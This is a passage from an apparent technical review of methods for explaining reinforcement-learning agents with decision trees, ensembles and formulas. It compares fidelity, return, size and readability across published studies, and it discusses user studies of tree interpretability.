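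When Vasic and colleagues reran the selected models to guard against lucky scores, MoËT stayed ahead in most cases. But the search on lunar lander allowed up to eight experts with a depth of up to 20, and a model at those limits would be far too large to read.

On cart-pole, every method achieved the maximum return of 200, and MoËT's fidelity was above 99 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for VIPER. However, the best MoËT model for this task is hardly an ensemble. It has two experts, each a single leaf with no tests, so the gate makes the whole decision. The hard policy that Vasic and colleagues print is to go right if

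$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and turning speed. This is a single oblique test. The best VIPER tree for the task had a depth of 6, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of oblique tests over plain ones and says little about the value of having several trees.

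In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged that MoËT's advantage over VIPER was too small to justify the more complex policy. That seems right if people have to read the policy and the gate is large, but the objection is weaker with a smaller gate.

Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, redesigned the method to make it easier to read. Their gate can use only two features, so a two-dimensional chart can show which tree covers each region. They always use the hard version, and their main experiments have three trees of depth 2, with at most 21 nodes in total. A reader finds the state on the chart and then follows at most two tests.

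Brüggenjürgen and colleagues tested the design on eight classification data sets, not on agents. With the two-feature gate, it was more accurate on six of them than single trees of up to depth 4, although a tree of depth 4 can have 31 nodes. On a data set of faults in steel plates, it classified 68 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the best of the small single trees. The comparison favours the mixture somewhat, because they tuned its settings over 500 trials and left those of the single trees at their defaults.

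Limiting the gate to two features usually did little harm. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the full gate's on five data sets, fell by ten points on one and rose on the other two. Forests of three depth-2 trees that voted on each case were the same size as the mixtures but less accurate on all eight data sets. With so few trees, letting each one specialise worked better than having them all vote on every case.

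### One tree for each action

*Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a different design, the Q-BSP (binary space partitioning) forest, in which each tree estimates the Q-value of one action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Cart-pole therefore needs two trees and lunar lander needs four. Each test is oblique but uses only two features, so it can still be drawn on a two-dimensional plot.

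The trees learn from a stream of states labelled with the teacher's Q-values. At each level, the algorithm makes several copies of a tree, adds random cuts to them, and favours the copies that score best. At first the score measured only how closely the tree matched the Q-values. The errors became very small, but the returns remained poor. In some crucial states, the Q-values of two actions are so close that a tiny error reverses their order. If the teacher's Q-values are 60.4 for "left" and 60.0 for "right", a tree that estimates 60.1 and 60.3 is off by only 0.3 on each but wrongly chooses "right".

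Jhunjhunwala and colleagues therefore added to the score a second term that measures how well the trees reproduce the teacher's ranking of the actions. With this term, the forest reached the maximum return of 200 on cart-pole, where its teacher averaged 194.9. On mountain car it scored −141.7, below its teacher's −130.3. Li and colleagues' regression trees, which copied Q-values without a ranking term, did badly on cart-pole.

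The forest was also small. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues list 45 leaves for cart-pole, compared with 416 for linear model U-trees, the earlier method with a formula in each leaf. The U-trees' return was 147.9. These comparisons are rough because Jhunjhunwala and colleagues took the U-tree figures from the original publication, where the trees copied a different network.

To explain an action, a reader has to follow one path in every tree and compare the results. The path in the "left" tree may show why pushing left is worth 60.4, but the agent pushed left because pushing right was worth less, and only the other tree explains the value of pushing right. The two trees also divide the states differently. If each has 20 leaves, there are up to 400 combinations of leaves, and neither tree alone shows which combinations lead to "left". A single tree with actions in its leaves shows this directly.

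### One tree for each agent

When several agents work together, each can have its own tree. Among the surrogate-tree works that Saulières surveys, MAVIPER is the only one with several agents. Milani and colleagues first tried a simple extension of VIPER, called IVIPER, which fits one agent's tree at a time while the neural-network teachers control the others. Each tree therefore learns to work with excellent teammates, but after training it has to work with small trees that make mistakes.

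MAVIPER trains the trees together. It differs from IVIPER in three ways:

- **Data:** all the agents use their current trees while the program collects states, so each tree learns from situations that the whole team of trees gets into.
- **Weights:** the program averages VIPER's weight for each state over what the other agents might do.
- **Growth:** the trees take turns to grow by one level. Before each turn, the program predicts what every agent's finished tree will do in each state, and it drops states where too few of the agents would act correctly.

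The last rule saves tests for states where they can help. If one agent's tree will make a serious mistake in some state, a correct action by its teammate may not rescue the team. In that case, there is no benefit in using one of the few tests in the teammate's tree on that state.

Coordination matters in one of the test tasks, where two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which is real. The defenders know which one, but their opponent does not. Guarding only the real target would reveal it, so the defenders need to split up. In tests of depth-4 trees against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33 per cent of episodes and MAVIPER's in about 77 per cent.

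The trees help to explain this difference. Milani and colleagues measured which features each defender's tree relied on. With MAVIPER, one defender mostly used the position of the first target and the other mostly used the position of the second. With IVIPER, which trains the trees separately, both defenders relied mainly on the real target and so ended up doing the same job.

MAVIPER was clearly better than IVIPER when three agents had to spread out over three targets, but in a chase between two predators and two prey, it was significantly better in only two of the settings tested. When a single tree replaced one network in a team of neural networks, the two methods often performed about equally well. With trees of depth 6, a team with one MAVIPER tree kept at least 75 per cent of its original performance in every task.

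A reader needs only one tree to see which conditions led a defender to the first target. But this may have been a good move because the other defender was heading for the second target, and that information is in the other defender's tree. A reader therefore needs all the trees to understand the team's plan.

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) trains soft trees without a teacher to control teams in StarCraft II battles. Each agent's Q-values are a weighted sum of the outputs of 32 trees, each with a depth of 3. The agents see only part of the battlefield, so each tree also receives a memory of earlier steps, which holds one number for each tree in the ensemble.

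A second set of trees combines the agents' values into an estimate for the whole team:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_i W_i\,Q_i, \qquad W_i > 0.$$

Because every weight is positive, raising any agent's own value also raises the team's. Each agent can therefore choose its own best action without consulting the others. Liu and colleagues interpret the weight $W_i$ as the agent's contribution. In one battle, two soldiers at the front had weights of 0.23 each, and a third that had fallen behind had 0.16. When one of the front soldiers died, its weight dropped to the lowest in the team. But the second set of trees is used only during training, so these weights do not explain why an agent chose an action.

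The soft trees performed about as well as neural networks. Liu and colleagues tested both as agents, using the same method to combine the agents' values. In three hard battles, teams of trees won 72, 84 and 85 per cent of games, and teams of recurrent networks won 69, 88 and 79 per cent. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

However, the trees are much harder to read than their depth suggests. Each has seven tests, so an agent's 32 trees contain 224 tests, and every test uses a weighted sum of all the agent's observations and all 32 memory numbers. Since the trees are soft, every leaf contributes to every decision. For the smallest battle, the whole model has 20,880 parameters, less than half as many as QMIX, a popular neural-network method. In most of the battles, though, the simplest network method had fewer parameters than the trees. Liu and colleagues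 say the ensemble gives up only a little interpretability, which is true of each tree, but nobody could work through all 32 to explain one action.

### Forests and boosted trees

In a random forest, every tree votes on every decision. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the vote. Gradient boosting adds the trees' outputs together and trains each new tree to correct the error left by the earlier ones.

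Suppose a teacher pushes with a force of 10 in some state and the boosted trees so far give 6. The next tree is trained to predict the missing 4, but a typical setting adds only a tenth of its output, so the total rises to 6.4. After ten such trees, the error is still about 1.4. These small steps make the model accurate and stable, but they spread the reason for an action over many trees.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (Brown and Petrik, 2018) argues that an ensemble can still be readable. It suggests measuring readability by the number of nodes, so that a few small trees would be about as easy to understand as one slightly deeper tree. This holds only if the reader can understand each tree separately. For example, a boosted tree that adds 0.4 to the force in some states makes little sense without the trees before it.

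Brown and Petrik's boosted trees worked well as surrogates. On mountain car they matched the network they copied, and on cart-pole they achieved the maximum return, which the network did not. They were much less successful as native agents. In that experiment, the algorithm added a tree after each batch of episodes to make rewarding actions more likely. A neural network began to get the maximum return on cart-pole after about 400 episodes, while the boosted trees only came close to it after 8,000 to 10,000. When Brown and Petrik capped the growing ensemble by replacing old trees with new ones, its performance fell and never fully recovered.

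Boosting has a clearer advantage on harder control tasks. For the Delft bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees on recordings of three simulated robots: the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. Training involved no practice on the task and no teacher to supply labels. The trees learned to predict the recorded action from the state, the time step and the return that the robot should still aim for. Each score in the table is an average over nine data sets, on a scale where 0 is a low reference return and 100 is a high one.

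| Policy | Size limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 6 | 76.8 |
| Single tree | depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| One tree for each joint | depth 20, 1,024 leaves | 38.1 |
| Single tree | depth 20, 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Single tree | depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Single tree | depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 |

The trees small enough to read scored less than a seventh as high as the boosted trees. Very large single trees came much closer, and on one hopper data set the single tree scored higher, 79.9 to 66.0. But on one walker data set, the boosted trees scored 86.2 and the single tree 32.9.

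Separate trees for each joint let an engineer investigate a faulty knee without reading the rest of the policy. They also scored 38.1, while a single tree scored 29.3 under the same limit of 1,024 leaves. Polenciuc suggests that the separate trees use their leaves more efficiently. But the limit appears to apply to each tree, so a robot with six joints could have six times as many leaves, which might explain the difference on its own.

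The requested return, or target, made all these policies harder to explain. During an episode, the program subtracts each reward from the target, so the same state can lead to different actions depending on how much reward the robot has already received. The single trees also responded erratically to changes in the target. In one test, raising the initial target from 0.85 to 0.90 increased a tree's score from 58.6 to 113.5. The boosted trees responded more regularly. All the scores in the table use the best target for each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

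### When a small tree beats a forest

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, found a case where a forest of 100 trees copied its teacher less well than a single tree did. The agent's task is to keep lines from overloading in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. It can choose from 219 actions, most of which change how equipment connects within a substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded the teacher, a network trained with PPO, only in states where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its capacity, and fitted both the tree and the forest to these recordings.

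| Model | Nodes | Fidelity | Average return | Episodes that lasted the full three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO teacher | – | – | 4,529.9 | 37 of 100 |
| Single tree, 100 leaves | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584.0 | 59 of 100 |
| Forest, 100 trees | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,580.6 | 59 of 100 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds think noisy labels probably explain the gap in fidelity. For each state, they recorded three actions sampled from PPO's action probabilities, so the same state could appear in the training data with contradictory labels. But they measured fidelity against the teacher's most probable action. They suggest that the forest blended the contradictory labels while the small tree settled on the most common action.

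Tree size could matter because a leaf that covers few states is more likely to learn the wrong action. Suppose the teacher gives action A a probability of 0.6 and action B 0.4, and each state is labelled with three random draws. B comes up at least twice about 35 per cent of the time, and a leaf that covers only that state would then learn the wrong action. A leaf that covers 100 similar states has 300 labels, and A will almost certainly be the most common. The single tree was limited to 100 leaves, so it had to group many states together. The forest's trees had 954 leaves each on average, so they could memorise more of the noise. Voting cannot fully correct this, because all the trees learn from samples of the same labels.

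This explanation is plausible but untested, so the result is not evidence that forests are generally worse at copying agents. Dmitruka and Freivalds could have tested the explanation by limiting the size of the forest's trees or by labelling each state with the teacher's most probable action.

The forest matched the teacher far less often than the single tree did, but the two kept the grid running for almost the same total time, 472,804 and 472,802 steps. Their disagreements must have been in states they rarely reached or between actions that worked about equally well. Both did better than the teacher, possibly because the teacher still chose some of its actions at random. Dmitruka and Freivalds prefer the single tree because the forest adds nothing to the return. Explaining an action takes at most 18 tests with the single tree, while the forest's trees have an average depth of 35.5, so a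 vote of the whole forest can involve more than 3,000 tests.

### Summarising an ensemble by its features

A large ensemble can contain thousands of tests, too many to read, so people usually summarise it by how much each feature matters. One common method is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between states and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If shuffling the pole's angle makes the predictions much worse, the angle is important. Another method adds up how much the tests on each feature reduce impurity across all the trees.

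Such a summary fits on one page, but it leaves out most of what a tree can show, including the thresholds, which action a high value favours, and whether a feature matters only when another has a certain value. Because it averages over many states, it also does not explain any particular action.

Different methods can rank the same features differently. For the Q-BSP forest on cart-pole, the impurity method put the pole's turning speed first (46 per cent of the total importance) and the cart's position second (23 per cent). Shuffling put position first (34 per cent) and turning speed second (30 per cent). Jhunjhunwala and colleagues conclude that the forest inherited almost all of the network's priorities, but only the ranking from shuffling matches the one they calculated for the network.

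All three rankings put the pole's angle last, which is odd because the task is to keep the pole upright. In Engelhardt and colleagues' single-test policy, the angle had the greatest effect on the return. A likely reason is that the forest predicts Q-values, which may depend mainly on how close the cart is to the edge of the track, even if the angle determines which push is better. A feature can therefore be important to the estimated values without influencing the choice of action much.

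A surrogate's importance scores may also differ from its teacher's. On the power grid, shuffling showed that the PPO network relied most on the load on one line, while the single tree and the forest both relied most on which part of a substation a certain piece of equipment was connected to. An engineer who saw only the forest's scores would misunderstand what the network responds to. This comparison is itself uncertain, because connections affect loads and permutation importance is unreliable when features are related.

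Liu and colleagues tested their importance scores for MIXRTs by setting a share of the features to zero at each step of play, choosing either the least or the most important ones. In a battle between two teams of three, the agents originally won every game. They still won 82 per cent without the least important fifth of the features, but only 13 per cent without the most important fifth. The scores therefore identify features that matter. In a harder battle of five against six, removing the least important 5 per cent of features lowered the win rate from 63 to 49 per cent, so a short list of top features would leave out information that the agents needed.

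### Turning an ensemble back into one tree

The alternative is to replace the ensemble with a single tree. In principle the replacement can be exact, because each combination of leaves gives a fixed output and one large tree can represent every combination. But ten trees with four leaves each have up to 1,048,576 combinations. Many are impossible, such as those that need the pole to lean both left and right, but the merged tree will probably still be too large to read.

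A smaller tree has to be an approximation. Vasic and colleagues cite Breiman and Shang's 1996 report *Born Again Trees* as an early example of approximating an ensemble with one tree. For an agent, the ensemble would become the teacher, and DAgger or VIPER could fit the tree as usual. An ensemble with a fixed output for each state can label as many states as needed without adding random noise, which would avoid the problem Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect in their data.

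If the ensemble is itself a surrogate, fitting a single tree to it adds a second layer of copying. Suppose a forest agrees with a network in 95 per cent of states, and a tree agrees with the forest in 90 per cent of the same states. The tree is then guaranteed to agree with the network in only 85 per cent of them. Fitting the tree directly to the network avoids the extra step, so using a forest makes sense only if it provides better labels or is the agent that needs explaining.

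The smaller tree also has an imitation gap, and how much return it loses as a result depends on the task. Polenciuc's readable trees did far worse than boosted trees on the simulated robots, although the readable trees learned from the recordings, not from the ensemble. On the power grid, a single tree of 100 leaves performed as well as the forest, so there was no reason to build the forest first.

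## Measuring fidelity, return and size

Fidelity and return are separate measurements. On the power grid, a tree and a forest kept the lines running for almost the same time, although one agreed with the teacher in 78 per cent of states and the other in 63 per cent.

### Two trees for one robot

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor of 100 cells and earns a point for each cell it crosses. It must jump over a hole in cell 30, and falling in ends the episode. In the other 99 cells, the left and right lanes are both safe, so the choice of lane doesn't affect the reward. The teacher jumps over the hole, keeps right in the 60 cells where a lamp is lit, and keeps left in the 39 dark cells.

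One surrogate tree tests only whether the lamp is lit, and it chooses the same lane as the teacher. Another tests only whether there is a hole. It jumps if there is one and otherwise keeps left.

| Tree | Leaves | Fidelity on the teacher's states | Fidelity on the tree's own states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp tree | 2 | 99% | 97% | 29 |
| Hole tree | 2 | 40% | 40% | 100 |

The lamp tree has a fidelity of 99 per cent but fails every time, because its only mistake ends the episode. Measuring fidelity on the states that the tree itself reaches barely reveals the problem. The tree visits 30 cells and chooses the teacher's action in 29 of them, and the fall ends the episode before it can make more mistakes. If the mistake had instead led to unfamiliar states, as when a badly pushed pole starts to lean, fidelity on the tree's own states would have dropped much further. If states where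 a mistake ends the episode came up at random in 1 per cent of steps, a tree that always got them wrong would survive a 500-step episode less than once in 100 attempts.

The hole tree gets the full return but misdescribes the teacher. A reader of the tree would conclude that the robot prefers the left lane and ignores the lamps. If someone then switched on all the lamps, the robot would move to the right lane, which the reader would not expect from the tree.

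Published results show both effects in milder forms. In *CDT*, one partly hardened tree for cart-pole disagreed with its teacher in about one state in six and still achieved the maximum return. On lunar lander, soft trees with 85.4 per cent fidelity averaged a return of 58, while slightly deeper ones with 87.6 per cent fidelity averaged 191, although the returns varied widely.

### A protocol for a finished tree

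A surrogate tree needs five measurements. A native tree needs only the last three.

1. Run the teacher for new episodes and count how often the tree picks the same action.
2. Let the tree act, ask the teacher what it would do in each state the tree reaches, and count again.
3. Run the tree and the teacher from the same starting states for many episodes. Record the average return, its spread and the number of failures.
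4. Record the number of leaves, the number of tests on a typical path, and the number of weights and thresholds.
5. Repeat the whole fitting procedure with new recordings and new random seeds. Check how often the resulting trees choose the same action and whether they test the same features.

Fidelity tests need whole new episodes because successive states are nearly identical. If the training and test data share episodes, the tree is tested on near-copies of its training examples. This similarity also makes large samples less informative than they look. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples. With that many independent states, a fidelity of 90 per cent would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, but the margin is wider if states come from the same episodes.

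A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If the teacher pushes left in 90 per cent of states, a tree with no tests that always pushes left has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Balanced accuracy exposes this by calculating fidelity separately for each of the teacher's actions and then averaging the results. The tree gets 100 per cent for "left" and 0 per cent for "right", so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. Where the teacher has Q-values, it also helps to report fidelity separately for states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return.

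As with the pruned lunar lander trees, the spread of the returns can reveal failures that are not apparent from the average. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the unpruned cart-pole tree had an average return of 488 with a standard deviation of 59. A tree that lasts all 500 steps in 96 episodes out of 100 and drops the pole at step 200 in the other four would have the same average and standard deviation.

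Al-Tamari and Kadour reported their tree's success rate and average return over 50 episodes separately from its agreement with the teacher, which is good practice. But detecting rare failures takes many episodes. Even a tree with no failures in 50 independent episodes could have a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Papers often divide the tree's return by the teacher's, which can mislead when returns are negative. In the pruning study, the pendulum tree scored −207 and its teacher −174. The ratio is 1.19, so the tree looks better than its teacher although it is worse. Kohler and colleagues avoid this in their comparison of imitation methods by rescaling returns so that a random agent scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

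### Which measure for which purpose

A tree that will replace its teacher should be judged mainly on return and failures. It can behave differently from the teacher without harm, as the hole tree does. But if the tree is meant to explain the teacher, it needs high fidelity, above all in the states the reader is asking about.

*ReShap* mixes up these purposes. For one weak lunar lander agent, a tree agreed with the agent in 78 per cent of states and had 45.6 per cent of its return. Logistic regression, which picks an action by comparing weighted sums of the features, agreed in only 73 per cent of states but had 198.4 per cent of the return. The paper therefore treats return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That would be the right choice for finding a better lander, but an engineer who wants to know why the original agent lands badly learns little from a model that lands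 much better. The tree's 78 per cent agreement is also too low to give the engineer a definite answer.

A surrogate can also help to find a teacher's faults, which requires measuring both fidelity and return. *ORCAID* extracts a rule from the surrogate, mirrors it, and makes the teacher follow the mirrored rule in the matching situation on the other side. If the return rises, the mirrored rule is an improvement and the teacher was handling that side badly. Fidelity is needed because it makes it likely that the original rule was the teacher's.

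### Teachers that disagree with themselves

Some teachers choose actions at random, so even a perfect tree cannot match every recorded action. Suppose a teacher pushes left with probability 0.7 in some state and right with probability 0.3. A tree with one action per leaf can match at most 70 per cent of the recorded actions there, by always pushing left. If the teacher chose again independently, it would match its recorded action only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

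*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this self-agreement for 200 simulated traders, each controlled by a language model. A trader reads the news and market data, writes an analysis of the day, then decides whether to buy or sell. Niu and colleagues had the model repeat each of 1,998 recorded decisions about 20 times. The new decisions matched the old ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.7 per cent when the model kept its original analysis, and 78.6 per cent when it had to write a new one first. A surrogate that matched 75 per cent of decisions without seeing the original analysis would therefore be almost as consistent with the trader as the trader is with itself.

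Niu and colleagues divide the surrogate's balanced accuracy by the teacher's self-agreement. This ratio should be reported with the raw figure, because a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 53 or 64 per cent, depending on whether the teacher rewrites its analysis, and a good surrogate can exceed 100 per cent. In the example above, always pushing left gives 70 divided by 58, or about 121 per cent.

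### Different trees from the same teacher

A tree that does well on all these measures may be one of many that would have done equally well. *CDT* tested this by training soft trees several times on the same recordings with the same settings. To compare two sets of trees, the study matched each test's list of weights with the most similar list in the other set and averaged the distances. It also measured the distance to trees with random weights, for scale. On lunar lander, the teacher was a hand-written controller that can itself be expressed as a tree, so the study could compare the learned trees with the true rule.

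| Trees | Between two refits | Refit to random tree | Refit to the teacher's own tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, cart-pole | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| Cascade (depths 1 and 2), cart-pole | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| Soft tree, lunar lander | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Cascade (depths 2 and 2), lunar lander | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Cascade (depths 3 and 3), lunar lander | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On cart-pole, the refitted trees were fairly similar to each other. On lunar lander, the distance between two trees fitted to the same data was more than half their distance from a random tree. They were about as far from the teacher's real tests as from random ones, even though trees of these sizes picked the teacher's action in 85 to 90 per cent of states.

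The explanations varied too. Three soft trees of depth 5 had test accuracies of 95.9, 97.9 and 97.8 per cent on lunar lander, but assigned considerably different importance to the features over the same recorded episode. The differences appeared with all three ways of calculating importance. If the last two trees each match the teacher that often, they must agree with each other in at least 95.7 per cent of the test states, so their explanations differ even though their behaviour is nearly the same. The paper's main results give an accuracy of only 87.6 per cent for this depth, and the paper does not explain the difference.

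The evidence supports not treating the features in a single fitted tree as the teacher's reasons. This is a narrower conclusion than *CDT*'s general advice against explaining agents by imitation. Such a tree can still predict what the teacher will do. The distances in the table may also overstate the differences between trees. "Go right if the angle is above zero" and "go left if the angle is below zero" are the same rule, but their weights have opposite signs, so the formula gives a large distance between them. Soft trees also start from random weights. CART does not, so its trees vary mainly when the recordings change, and the size of that effect has to be measured separately for each agent.

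An experiment with known rules shows that many different trees can have high fidelity to the same model's answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden decision trees. Each input had ten named fields, and the hidden tree used between one and four of them. One method for recovering the rule took ten of a model's answers, sampled many trees that fitted all ten, and had them vote on new inputs. Every tree in the vote therefore had 100 per cent fidelity on those ten examples.

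For models not trained to explain themselves, the vote predicted 97 per cent of new answers when the hidden tree had depth 1, 87 per cent at depth 2, 66 per cent at depth 3 and 58 per cent at depth 4. Guessing would get about 50 per cent. A score for naming the right fields fell from 93 to 45 out of 100. Ten examples are few, but an agent's recordings may contain no more than ten from a rare kind of emergency.

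The practical remedy is to fit perhaps ten trees and report what they have in common. If nine of them begin by testing the pole's angle, that test deserves more trust than one that appears in a single tree. Even so, a recurring test doesn't prove that the teacher uses that feature, since the trees may all rely on a feature that is only correlated with the one the teacher uses.

### What a leaf count misses

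Leaf count, the usual proxy for readability, does not measure whether the tests mean anything to a reader. In *ReShap*'s tree for Ms. Pac-Man, one path checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. The path is short, but its features are unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a reader learns nothing about the game from it. The pruning study cites work by Alex Freitas for the converse point that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its features are easy to understand.

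A leaf count also does not show how much of the tree a reader needs to understand one decision. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have a maximum depth of 15, so explaining any action takes at most 15 tests, which a person could check by hand. But each agent's tree has about 1,801 leaves, or about 4,201 with a maximum depth of 20, which is too many to check the whole policy that way.

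Maximum depth can also overstate how many tests a typical decision needs. Suppose a tree with eight leaves is a chain, where each test either gives an action or passes the state to the next test. If 80 per cent of states stop at the first test, 10 per cent at the second, 4 per cent at the third, 2 per cent at the fourth, and 1 per cent reach each of the last four leaves, the average path has 1.45 tests. The chain has a depth of 7, but for most states it is quicker to follow than a balanced tree with eight leaves, which always needs three tests. The long paths still matter if they lead to the emergency actions, so the average should be reported with the maximum.

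Leaf counts are even less useful for comparing different kinds of tree. The oblique cart-pole tree had fewer than half as many nodes as the plain one but just as many numbers and actions to read.

### Measuring policies as programs

In their 2025 evaluation of about 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues compared trees with linear policies and small neural networks without recruiting human readers. They measured each policy as a computer program. The time it takes to choose one action represents the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. The distinction comes from Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that a person reads only part of a tree to follow one action, and that a very deep tree may be harder to read in full than a compact network.

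For a fair comparison, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each calculation written out and no calls to fast library code. The linear policy for mountain car, for example, became three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, and then comparisons to find the largest sum. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly identical scores whatever their size, because the library code hid the differences.

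On the classic control tasks, trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between return and simplicity depended on the task. It was a small network on lunar lander and a tree on Pong. On lunar lander, return fell only when policies became very simple, and on Pong the only policies that solved the game were fairly simple.

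Kohler and colleagues also examined which properties of a task best predicted how simple its good policies were. The number of features was the most important predictor, accounting for 81 per cent of the total importance for running time and 36 per cent for size.

These measurements are easy to make and repeat, and they roughly agree with earlier user studies of other models. But a processor is a poor model of a human reader because it multiplies two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, which a person cannot do. Renaming "pole_angle" as "s[2]" also makes a program shorter but harder to understand. About 35,000 of the policies were for classic control tasks and only about 400 were for Atari games, so the result for Pong is based on far fewer policies than the result for lunar lander.

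### When a formula is shorter than a tree

Some simple rules are awkward to express as a decision tree of any size. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) studied simulated creatures that move around a grid and eat grass. A small neural network controls each creature. It has 11 inputs, including the creature's age and the amount of grass in each direction, and five possible actions. To explain a network, they recorded its actions on random inputs and had a second model, trained on about 450,000 random formulas, write a formula that would produce the same actions.

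For one creature, the formula was

$$\text{argmax}(\text{grass left},\ \text{grass up},\ \text{grass right},\ \text{age}).$$

The creature goes left, up or right, whichever direction has the most grass, but goes down if its age value is larger than all three grass values. All inputs range from 0 to 1, so age can be compared with grass, though the comparison is odd. The formula gave the wrong action for three of 512 random inputs.

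Wang and colleagues also fitted CART trees with at most 5, 10 or 20 tests to such creatures. They argue that a reader has to trace even a five-test tree path by path to understand the policy, while a formula gives the rule in one line. The rule's structure supports this, because comparing two amounts of grass creates a diagonal border, which a plain tree can only approximate with a staircase. Even a tree that could compare two inputs directly would need three comparisons on each path to find the largest of four numbers, for a total of seven tests and eight leaves.

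This is a single example from a preliminary experiment, and nobody tested whether people found the formula easier to understand. The random inputs may differ from those a living creature meets, so the formula's fidelity in normal life is unknown. The formula is short partly because Wang and colleagues included "argmax" in their formula language. Trees have the advantage when an agent behaves differently in different regions, as in the cart-pole swing-up task, where a single formula would have to combine several unrelated rules.

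### Which agents the evidence covers

Almost all the measurements come from agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Kohler and colleagues' 16 tasks are eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The control tasks and robots have 2 to 24 features, while the Atari games have 20 to 452 features describing objects on the screen.

There is much less evidence for agents controlled by language models. Niu and colleagues fitted gradient-boosted trees to their simulated traders as a baseline for a small neural network, their main interest. Using structured data such as the trader's account and market indicators, the boosted trees predicted whether a trader would buy or sell with a balanced accuracy of 80.6 per cent. The neural network, which also had the trader's written analysis, reached 83.5 per cent. The boosted ensemble could contain up to 300 trees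 with 31 leaves each and was not meant to be read.

The traders' written analysis is also hard to use in a readable tree. For the first decision of each day, boosted trees given only the structured data reached 74.2 per cent, while trees given only the trader's analysis reached 90.8 per cent. Much of what determines the decision is therefore in the text. But the trees needed the text as a list of 1,024 unnamed numbers, and a test on one of those numbers would mean no more to a reader than "feature 13" does in Ms. Pac-Man. The models in *Pando* are also language models, and their inputs have readable names, but each makes a single decision instead of acting over time.

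## Testing whether people understand the tree

Researchers can measure a tree's size by counting its leaves, but they need experiments with people to find out whether readers understand the tree. Such experiments are rare for trees that describe agents, and most of them test something easier than understanding the agent.

### What a good test asks

The usual task is prediction: the participant sees a state and says what the agent will do next. How much this tests depends on whether the participant can still see the tree. People who can see the four-leaf cart-pole tree can answer by comparing numbers with thresholds, even if they don't know what the agent is trying to do. If the experimenter takes the tree away first, participants need to have learned the rule.

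It is harder to say what would change the action, for example how far the pole would have to lean before the agent pushed the other way. The participant has to find the threshold that matters and check where the other branch leads. An experimenter could also plant a fault, such as a branch that drives the cart off the track, and count how many participants spot it. Finding faults is close to what an engineer would use a tree for, but user studies have concentrated on prediction.

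Researchers can also have people work with the agent and record their joint score. This score depends on the agent's skill as well as the person's understanding. In one kitchen of Paleja and colleagues' cooking game, for example, people scored highest when paired with a network they couldn't read.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the tree's action or the agent's counts as correct. If it is the tree's, participants can get full marks even when the tree does not match the agent's behavior.

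Ratings of trust or satisfaction measure how people feel about an explanation. They help predict whether people will use it, but a wrong explanation that sounds confident can score well. More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, so a proper test would include good and bad agents and check whether people trust the good ones more.

### Following a small tree

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a neural network. The researchers had simplified the network by rounding each weight to one of two values and removing the nonlinear steps, so that people could calculate its output by hand. For each policy, the participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how usable and interpretable the policy was.

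Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

This is good evidence that a small tree is easier to work through by hand than a network, but it shows little about whether the participants understood how the agent balances the pole. The main results also omit how many answers were right, so participants may have been faster partly because they answered carelessly.

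### Numbered features and the ReShap study

Participants in the *ReShap* human study also had to work through a tree, but the tree's features had numbers instead of names. *ReShap* builds on SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao published in 2025. SILVER starts from Shapley values, which divide the credit for an agent's output among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

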